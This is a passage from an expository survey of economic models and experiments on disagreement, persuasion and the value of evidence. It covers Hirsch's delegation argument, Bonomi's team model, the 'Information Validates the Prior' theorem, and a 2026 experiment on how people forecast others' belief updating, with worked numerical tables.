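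Che and Kartik argued against delegation because an agent who can act on his own opinion has less reason to search for evidence. In Hirsch's model, the agent produces evidence by doing his job, so letting him follow his own opinion gives both him and the principal more evidence to learn from.

Hirsch's article for general readers, *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier to solve ...* (2016), describes where the argument should apply. Experiments are impractical when the stakes are too high (as in war), outcomes are hard to measure (as with civil rights) or events move too fast (as in a financial crisis). They are more practical in policing, education, pollution control and political campaigns. For example, a mayor who doubts that body cameras will improve relations with the public should still let a new police chief try them.

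The disagreement must also be about beliefs. If the agent has different goals, a failed policy won't change them, and he may sabotage a policy he dislikes. Hirsch therefore predicted that organisations whose members disagree about facts will run more experiments than those whose members disagree about goals, and that the people who carry out policy will propose more of those experiments.

The strategy can also backfire. Many observers thought John Boehner, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, let the Tea Party wing of the Republicans shut down the government to show them it was futile. The Tea Party became bolder, and Boehner later lost the speakership. Hirsch suggested that the two sides may have had different goals, or that the strategy was reasonable but happened to fail. Both explanations are plausible, but if either is always available, such cases can't count against the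 theory. To test the theory, somebody would have to establish what the two sides disagreed about before the experiment began.

### Teams whose output is the evidence

The principal in Hirsch's model persuades the agent by letting him fail, but colleagues can also persuade each other by succeeding. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) gives the iPhone as an example. Steve Jobs at first thought the product was a dead end, but a group of engineers who disagreed secretly built prototypes until one was good enough to change his mind.

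In Bonomi's model, a team works for two periods with a technology that is either good or poor. Each member chooses an effort level, half the square of which is subtracted from their payoff, and the team's chance of a breakthrough is the sum of the efforts. A breakthrough is worth more if the technology is good, so its value reveals the technology's quality to everyone. If there is no breakthrough, nobody learns anything, because a breakthrough is equally likely with either technology. The members know each other's priors but cannot see each other's effort.

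In the second period, each member's effort equals the return he or she expects from a breakthrough. Everyone shares in the returns, so Ann wants Bob to be as optimistic as possible by then. In a team of two,

Ann's early effort = *A* + β × *A* × (*A* − *B*) + 1.5 × β × variance of the return

where *A* and *B* are the returns that Ann and Bob expect, Ann's prior determines the variance, and β is the weight on the second period. The middle term is the persuasion motive. It is positive if Ann is more optimistic than Bob, because she expects a breakthrough to encourage him. For Bob it is negative. He expects a breakthrough to disappoint her and make her work less, so he does less to bring one about.

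The optimist's extra effort outweighs the pessimist's reduction, because each multiplies the expected change in the other's effort by their own expected return, and the optimist's is higher. Their persuasion terms add up to β × (*A* − *B*)².

Suppose a breakthrough is worth 0.24 to each member if the technology is good and 0.04 if it is poor, and β is 1. The next table compares three teams with the same average prior. A manager with a prior of 0.5 calculates the expected output over both periods.

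| Priors of the two members | Early effort from current returns | From persuasion | From uncertainty reduction | Total early effort | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.310 | 0.0888 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.0894 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.28 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.0904 |

Bonomi proved that if average optimism stays the same, expected output rises with disagreement in a team of any size. This is true whatever prior the manager uses to calculate expected output, so here we don't have to decide whose beliefs should count. But the members must know that they disagree. If Ann and Bob, at 0.8 and 0.2, each assumed that the other was like-minded, the persuasion terms would disappear. Their total early effort would be 0.299, less than in the team where both are at 0.5, because people with stronger opinions see less need to learn.

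In this example, even complete disagreement raises output by less than 2 per cent. Bonomi assumes that returns are low enough that a breakthrough is never certain. Under that assumption, disagreement can add at most about 5 per cent to the early effort of a two-person team with an average prior of 0.5.

*The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) compares a disagreeing team with the average like-minded team in a related model and finds a less uniform result. If the technology is actually poor, disagreement can raise or lower expected output, and any increase comes entirely from the optimist's attempt to persuade.

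With one technology, the most productive team would be two complete optimists, but a manager may not have enough optimists. Bonomi proved that a manager who has to divide a large workforce into pairs should match the most optimistic person with the most pessimistic, the next most optimistic with the next most pessimistic, and so on. Suppose two people are at 0.8 and two are at 0.2. With the numbers above, pairing like with like gives a total expected output of 0.170, while mixed pairs give 0.179, about 5 per cent more.

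Disagreement has a larger effect when there are two technologies and each member favours a different one. Suppose Ann is sure that technology A is good and B is poor, and Bob is sure of the opposite. Each works on their own favourite and expects a breakthrough to win the other over. Neither has a reason to hold back, since neither expects the other's success to discourage them. Each makes an early effort of 0.29, compared with 0.24 for each member of a team in which both are sure that both technologies are good.

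If both technologies are good, the disagreeing pair produces more than any like-minded pair, and each member is better off. Like an adviser who agrees with the decision maker, like-minded colleagues work too little because each ignores what the other gains. The wish to persuade brings the disagreeing pair closer to the best early effort for the pair, which would be 0.48 each.

If both technologies are poor, the extra effort can do harm by revealing the truth sooner. After a breakthrough with A, Ann would think both technologies poor, and her effort would drop to 0.04. A pair who had started optimistic about both would switch to B and keep working hard. Bonomi found that the disagreeing pair is still more productive, whatever probability the manager gives to each technology being good, if β is below a certain limit. The limit is the return from a poor technology divided by the difference between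 the two returns, which in the example is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 0.2. If the second period matters more than that, the manager should choose a disagreeing pair only if the technologies are likely enough to be good.

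## Each side expects the evidence to favour it: a theorem of 2021 and a test of 2026

The partners, bargainers and advisers in the earlier models all expect evidence to persuade the other side. Each model derives this from its own assumptions, such as normal distributions or a run of random draws. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik and colleagues, 2021) proves it for a much wider class of beliefs and experiments. The theorem also shows that if one experiment is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense, Ann expects the more informative one to bring Bob's average posterior closer to her prior, and Bob expects it to bring Ann's average posterior closer to his.

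### Why each expects to win the other over

Suppose Ann's prior on water is 0.8, Bob's is 0.2, and a test with accuracy 0.90 is available. If there is water, Bob will probably see a "water" result, and his posterior averages 0.63. If there is none, it averages 0.09. Ann and Bob agree on both figures but weight them by their own priors. Bob gives the first a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8, so his expected posterior is 0.2, equal to his prior, as the martingale property requires. Ann reverses the weights and expects Bob's posterior to average 0.52.

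| Accuracy of the test | Bob's average posterior if there is water | If there is none | Ann's forecast of his posterior | His own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Bob likewise expects the tests to move Ann towards his view, with the weaker one lowering her probability from 0.8 to 0.76 and the stronger one lowering it to 0.48.

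Evidence tends to move people towards the truth, and each person thinks their own view is probably true. Alejandro Francetich and David Kreps proved in 2014 that if an event is true, a person who updates by Bayes' rule will on average become more confident of it, or at least no less confident. Kartik and colleagues note that when there are only two states, this result is equivalent to theirs.

The theorem is easiest to prove when updating is linear, as it was for the depth of the water. Each person's posterior mean is then *w* × test result + (1 − *w*) × prior mean, and *w* is larger for a more informative test.

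1. Ann expects her own posterior mean to equal her prior mean. By the formula, this is possible only if she expects the test result, on average, to equal her prior mean too.
2. Putting that average result into Bob's formula, she expects his posterior mean to be *w* × her prior mean + (1 − *w*) × his prior mean.
3. This number lies between the two prior means and moves towards hers as *w* rises.

In the shared project, *w* was 0.5 and Ann expected the test to bring Bob from 40 metres to 50. If *w* were 0.8, she would expect it to bring him to 56.

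The general proof uses the fact that the less informative test is a garbling of the other, so we can imagine that Bob hears the garbled result first and the original afterwards. In the two-state example, a garbled "dry" result from the 0.65 test lowers Bob's probability of water to 0.12, and he expects the original result to leave it there on average. Ann's probability is still 0.68 after the same garbled result, so she thinks an original result of "water" is more likely than he does, and she expects the original to raise his probability to 0.40 on average. If the garbled result is "water", his probability rises to 0.32, and she expects the original to raise it to 0.60 on average. Whatever the garbled result, she expects the better test to move his probability further towards hers.

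### When the forecast fails

This argument has two requirements. Ann must remain the more optimistic of the two after every garbled result, and results that she considers more likely than Bob does must raise his estimate. With two states, both always hold. With three or more, the theorem needs two conditions:

- The priors are *likelihood-ratio ordered*. If Ann has the higher mean, the ratio of her probability to Bob's never falls as we go from a lower state to a higher one.
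- The experiments have the *monotone likelihood-ratio property*. Their results can be ranked so that, for any two states, a higher result never favours the lower state more than a lower result does.

Kartik and colleagues split the conclusion into three parts, which do not all need both conditions.

| Part | What Ann expects of Bob's average posterior mean | Condition on the priors | Condition on the experiments |
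|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | It moves towards her prior mean | At every level, the person with the higher mean gives at least as much probability to states above that level | Monotone property |
| Undershooting | It does not move past her prior mean | Likelihood-ratio order | None |
| Intensity | It moves more when the experiment is more informative | Likelihood-ratio order | Monotone property, for the more informative experiment only |

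Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior*, give a case in which even the predicted direction is wrong. Suppose the water is 10, 20 or 30 metres down. Ann is certain that it is at 10. Bob rules out 10 and thinks 20 and 30 equally likely, so his mean is 25. A test shows only whether the water is at 20. Ann is sure the result will be "not 20", which will lead Bob to conclude that the water is at 30. She therefore expects the test to move his mean from 25 to 30, further from her estimate of 10. The test lacks the monotone property because "not 20" favours both the lowest depth and the highest over the middle one.

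The example also works without certainty. If Ann assigns the three depths probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and Bob assigns them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, she expects the test to raise his mean from 24.5 to 27.8. The politician in Alonso and Câmara's model uses the same kind of test to make an optimistic bureaucrat more optimistic.

Undershooting can fail even with a well-behaved test. Suppose Ann gives depths of 10, 20 and 30 probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, while Bob gives them 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35. Her mean is 17 and his is 22.5. A test shows whether the water is at 10. If it isn't, Ann will think 30 most likely, but Bob will think 20 most likely, and his mean will rise only to 23.9. Averaging over the two results, she expects his mean to fall to 15.6, which is below her own prior mean.

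When the conditions of the theorem hold, both people also expect to disagree less after seeing the evidence, and less still if the evidence is better. No result can reverse the order of their means, so the expected gap is the difference between their expected means. Ann expects her own mean to stay the same on average and Bob's to move towards it. She expects the 0.65 test to narrow the gap from 0.60 to 0.56, and the 0.90 test to 0.28.

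A particular result can still widen their disagreement. Suppose Ann starts at 0.5 and Bob at 0.1, and they commission a survey with accuracy 0.8. A "water" result moves them to 0.80 and 0.31, which widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.49. A "dry" result narrows it to 0.17. Ann thinks the two results are equally likely, so she expects a gap of 0.33 on average. Bob thinks a "dry" result is more likely, so he expects an average gap of 0.26.

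Kartik and colleagues point out that the same logic connects the earlier models, giving Che and Kartik's adviser a reason to search, Yildiz's bargainers a reason to wait and Hirsch's principal a reason to let the agent try his own policy. But the theorem concerns only Bob's average belief. If he faces an all-or-nothing decision, moving that average may, as before, not benefit Ann.

### Accurate tests that people avoid

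The theorem also applies when people's beliefs differ only because one of them has private information. Suppose many owners are selling fields. Each has a private probability that her field has water, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers pay a price equal to their own probability of water. An owner can pay 0.3 for a public test, and buyers assume that owners who don't take it have poor fields.

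An owner who is only just willing to take the test looks the same to buyers as owners with better fields, so before the result arrives buyers think more highly of her field than she does. By the theorem, she expects a more accurate test to lower their opinion further towards her own. More accurate tests therefore attract fewer owners.

| Accuracy of the test | Share of owners who take it |
|---|---|
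| 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 40% |

If the test only affects the price, owners as a group are better off with the accurate test, because fewer owners pay for testing and the average price is 0.5 in every case. A firm that sells tests has the opposite interest. In this example, it could sell every owner a worthless certificate for 0.5, because buyers would assume that a field without one was dry.

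The same reasoning limits exaggeration. Suppose a seller privately puts the probability of water at 0.5 but could persuade a buyer that it is 0.8. With no other evidence, the lie raises the buyer's probability by 0.30. If the buyer will also see an independent test, the seller expects the test to undo part of that increase. The expected gain falls to 0.28 with a test of accuracy 0.65 and to 0.14 with one of accuracy 0.90. Better outside evidence therefore reduces exaggeration when exaggerating is costly.

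This effect depends on the seller's reward being proportional to the buyer's probability. Kartik and colleagues show in the appendix that it reverses if the reward is proportional to the buyer's odds. The lie raises the odds from 1 to 4, so the seller gains 3 without a test. The average gain rises to 3.6 with the first test and 13.7 with the second, because a favourable result multiplies odds that are already high.

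### How one expert's research discourages another's

Kartik and colleagues found in 2017 that biased experts who share the decision maker's prior may do less research when others are also advising. An early version of the theorem explains this result.

Suppose Bob starts at 0.5 and an expert wants his probability of water to be as high as possible. He thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining a survey with accuracy 0.8. She will show him a "water" result and hide a "dry" one, so if she reports nothing, he lowers his probability to 0.4. Obtaining the survey helps her only if the result is "water", which happens half the time and raises Bob's probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The survey is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to her.

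Now suppose a rival who wants Bob's probability to be low has the same chance of obtaining an independent survey and will show him only a "dry" result. If the first expert shows Bob a "water" result, they both hold a probability of 0.8, and she expects the rival's report or silence to leave him there on average. Without that result, Bob would be at 0.4, which is too low given what her survey would have shown. The rival's report or silence would partly correct this error, bringing him to 0.44 on average. She therefore loses less by not having the survey, and its value to her falls to 0.18. If the rival were certain to obtain a survey, the value would fall to 0.13.

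A second expert on her own side, with the same chance of a survey, would also reduce its value, to 0.17, so rivalry isn't the cause. In both cases, someone else's evidence partly substitutes for hers.

These experts do research only because they can hide the results. If Bob were sure to see the evidence, they would expect to gain nothing from it, like a driller who shares his prior. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, found that more freedom to conceal can therefore lead experts to reveal more.

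Other experts can also affect whether someone publishes evidence she already has. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies experts who must pay either to disclose evidence or to conceal it. Suppose an expert's evidence puts her probability at 0.6, her silence would leave Bob's at 0.4, and publishing costs 0.15. If she is the only source, publishing gains her 0.2, so she publishes. If Bob will also see an independent test with accuracy 0.90, she expects the test to bring him to 0.53 even if she stays silent. Publishing would then gain her only 0.07, which is less than it costs, so she doesn't publish.

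Where concealment is costly, perhaps because a regulator fines companies that hide safety reports, the presence of other experts leads each one to disclose more. A company hides evidence to stop Bob's opinion from falling, but if it expects other sources to correct him anyway, hiding the evidence achieves less. If neither disclosure nor concealment is costly, other experts make no difference to what each one discloses. A court or regulator therefore cannot assume that hearing from both sides will bring out more evidence. When disclosure is expensive, adding a second party can leave the court or regulator worse informed, even if the two parties have opposite interests.

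### Do people expect this of each other?

The theorem describes people who use Bayes' rule and expect others to do the same. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether real people make such forecasts. They recruited about 600 Americans online and asked them about 12 factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of keratin and that the United States spent more than 10 per cent of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid.

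In the first half of the experiment, participants said how likely they thought each of six statements was to be true. They then saw a signal, knowing whether it was right 65 or 90 per cent of the time, and gave a new probability. In the second half, the three groups did different tasks with the other six statements.

| Participants | Task in the second half |
|---|---|
| 201 | Update their own beliefs again |
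| 198 | See another person's prior, the accuracy and the signal, and predict that person's posterior |
| 202 | See a prior that several people shared and the accuracy, but not the signals, and predict those people's average posterior |

The last group's task matches Ann's in the theorem. Participants had a reason to think about their predictions, because accurate ones improved their chances of a $10 bonus.

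Participants whose own priors were within 5 points of the prior they saw expected almost no average movement. The shift they expected was not statistically significant with the weak signal and was about 5 points with the strong one. When the priors differed, participants expected the others to move towards them by about 12 points with the weak signal and another 5 with the strong one.

Both results were in the direction the theorem predicts, but accuracy mattered much less than Bayes' rule predicts. It made little or no difference among pairs whose priors were within 40 points of each other. Among pairs further apart, the strong signal added about 10 points to the median shift. For Ann and Bob, who are 60 points apart, Bayes' rule predicts that it adds 28.

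On the three politically sensitive statements, which concerned foreign aid, economic growth under Democratic and Republican presidents, and the share of Americans who are black, participants still expected other people to move towards them, but again no further with a strong signal than with a weak one. Three statements are too few to show that this is true of politics in general.

### Why accuracy mattered so little

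Agranov and Detkova explain the result with a model that David Grether proposed in 1980:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^*c* × (accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))^*d*

Under Bayes' rule, *c* and *d* are both 1. Lower values mean that a person gives too little weight to the prior (*c*) or the signal (*d*). The estimates of *c* and *d* were 0.55 and 0.46 when participants updated their own beliefs, and 0.31 and 0.43 when they predicted other people's beliefs after a known signal. They expected others to treat prior odds of 1 to 4 as about 2 to 3, and to multiply those odds by only 2.6 after a strong favourable signal, instead of the 9 that follows from Bayes' rule.

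The table applies these estimates to the example of Ann at 0.8 and Bob at 0.2. It gives Bob's average posterior when we use Ann's prior to calculate the probability of each signal.

| Accuracy | If Bob uses Bayes' rule | If he updates as participants did | If he updates as participants expected others to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Effect of the better signal | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

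Participants were therefore roughly right about how little accuracy matters to other people. Their larger mistake was to expect too much movement after a weak signal.

The table also suggests that some of the 12-point shift, which looks like confidence in one's own view, may come from a general tendency to guess towards the middle. In the last column, most of the movement occurs because Bob's beliefs drift towards 0.5, which is also in Ann's direction. By the same estimates, somebody who shared Bob's prior of 0.2 would expect the weak signal to raise Bob's belief to 0.38. Participants who did share a prior expected less drift. At a prior of 0.2, the fitted median of their forecasts is 0.25 and the fitted average is 0.32, so the model does not fully explain the forecasts of people who agreed.

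A second possible cause is that participants considered the other person's prior when judging which signal was likely. Ann should use only her own prior for this, but forecasts that gave equal weight to both priors fitted the data reasonably well. With equal weights, the figures in the last column would be 0.40 and 0.41, so accuracy would hardly matter. Over the whole experiment, however, flattening the signal probabilities did not improve the fit once the model allowed for weak updating, so Agranov and Detkova attribute most of the effect to weak updating.

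These forecasts would distort spending on evidence. Suppose Ann's fee equals Bob's probability of water, as in the example of the driller. If both use Bayes' rule, the weak test is worth 0.04 to her and the strong one 0.32, so she would pay up to 0.28 for the extra accuracy. If she forecasts as the participants did, she values the weak test at 0.21 and the extra accuracy at only 0.11. She would buy weak evidence too readily and spend too little on accuracy. If she only wants to persuade people like the participants, spending less on accuracy is sensible, because they also respond to it weakly. But she would also give up the benefit of better-fitted decisions, which depends on accuracy.

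Agranov and Detkova suggest that several weak signals might persuade people better than a single strong signal carrying the same information, though they did not test this.

They also found that people who claim to be certain can still change their minds. By Bayes' rule, no signal can move a prior of 0 or 1. Among participants who gave such a prior and then saw a contradictory signal, the median confidence in their original answer fell from 100 to 80 per cent and the average fell to 63. Other participants expected this. It may therefore be worth trying to persuade a partner who says he is certain, even though in theory it is pointless.

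### People who dislike disagreeing

So far, Ann has cared about disagreement only because it leads Bob to make decisions she considers bad. Many people also find disagreement unpleasant in itself. Behavioural scientists writing in Fortune (2026) reported that other people's beliefs disturb us more when we think they rest on incorrect information than when they merely differ from ours.

In *Disliking to disagree*, Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026) model a sender who may have hard evidence and wants the receiver to think that the two of them agree. They measure perceived disagreement by the gap the receiver expects would remain if he had seen everything the sender has seen, so a gap that exists only because one of them lacks information does not count.

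What Ann hides depends on how firmly she and Bob each hold their opinion. Suppose we measure depth from Bob's best guess in units of ten metres, and Ann's prior has mean 2 and variance 1, while Bob's has mean 0 and variance 0.25. If the noise in her signal has variance 1, she gives the signal a weight of 0.5 and he gives it 0.2.

| Signal | Ann's new guess | Bob's new guess if he sees it | Disagreement |
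|---|---|---|---|
| −3.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

If she reports nothing, Bob assumes that they disagree by about 2, as they did at the start. She therefore hides signals above about 3.3, which by her own prior are 17 per cent of those she might find. These signals support her view most strongly, and Che and Kartik's adviser would be eager to show them to Bob. This sender hides them because Bob is too confident in his prior to move as far as she would, so showing them would widen the gap. The signals she discloses tend to fit the prior of the more confident person, here Bob. If they were equally confident, every signal would narrow the gap, and she would disclose everything.

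When Bob and the sender differ in confidence, he learns more from her the further her prior mean is from his. Her silence then reminds him of a larger disagreement, so she has more reason to disclose her evidence. Che and Kartik also recommended an adviser who disagrees, but because she works harder to find evidence. Here Bob benefits even if the sender's chance of having evidence is fixed. But the sender would rather talk to someone who already agrees with her, so if senders choose their audiences, people hear mostly from the senders they learn least from.

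In an earlier version of the paper, Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement (2019) consider whether such people would pay for evidence. Two people who dislike disagreement can pay to see a public signal, which arrives only if both agree to pay. With two states, the signal's value to Ann equals the reduction she expects in their disagreement, which is also how far she expects Bob's belief to move towards hers. In the next table, her prior is 0.8 and the signal's accuracy is 0.8.

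| Bob's prior | Value of the signal to Ann |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

Ann will pay most if Bob leans the other way but is not too sure. If he already agrees with her, they have no disagreement to reduce, and if he is nearly certain, the signal won't change his mind. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that a two-person committee is most likely to obtain the signal when its members' priors are equally far from 0.5, on opposite sides and not extreme.

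With more than two states, such people may pay to avoid evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob both guess that the water is 60 metres down, but Ann is less sure, so she gives a test result a weight of 0.5 and Bob gives it 0.2. A result of 80 metres moves her to 70 and him to 64. They agreed before the test and disagree after it, so if they cared only about agreement, they would both refuse to run it. Their priors have different variances and are not likelihood-ratio ordered, so the theorem's conclusion that evidence reduces expected disagreement does not apply.

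### Measuring what people will pay

Agranov and Detkova measured people's forecasts but not their purchases of evidence. A direct test of the persuasion motive would have to measure how spending on evidence changes as people's priors move further apart. Existing laboratory experiments come close but do not measure this.

*Information gatekeepers* reports an experiment in which two adversaries, who had opposed interests but not different priors, could pay for public evidence to influence a decision maker. In theory, when evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that person should collect less and the other more. The participants behaved much as the theory predicts, making mistakes in 15 per cent of cases. But their mistakes leaned towards buying too much, with an over-sampling rate of 39 per cent and an under-sampling rate of 8 per cent. If people buy too much evidence even without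 a difference in priors, heavy spending alone does not show that they want to persuade someone who disagrees.

Agranov and Detkova also describe preliminary results from Trujano-Ochoa on what people will pay for information that someone else will use on their behalf. People expected others to update much as they did themselves, but paid significantly less when the outcome depended on how the other person used the information. This would weaken the motive to inform a partner, whatever the partner's prior.

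The 2026 experiment could be adapted to measure the persuasion motive, since it already records both people's priors and the accuracy of the signal. An experimenter could have the second person make a decision for both of them, and let the first person bid to have the second see a signal. If this motive is real, bids should rise with the distance between the priors, at least until the second person is too sure for a signal to change the decision. A comparison group in which the first person decides alone would show how much of each bid came from uncertainty rather than the hope of persuading.
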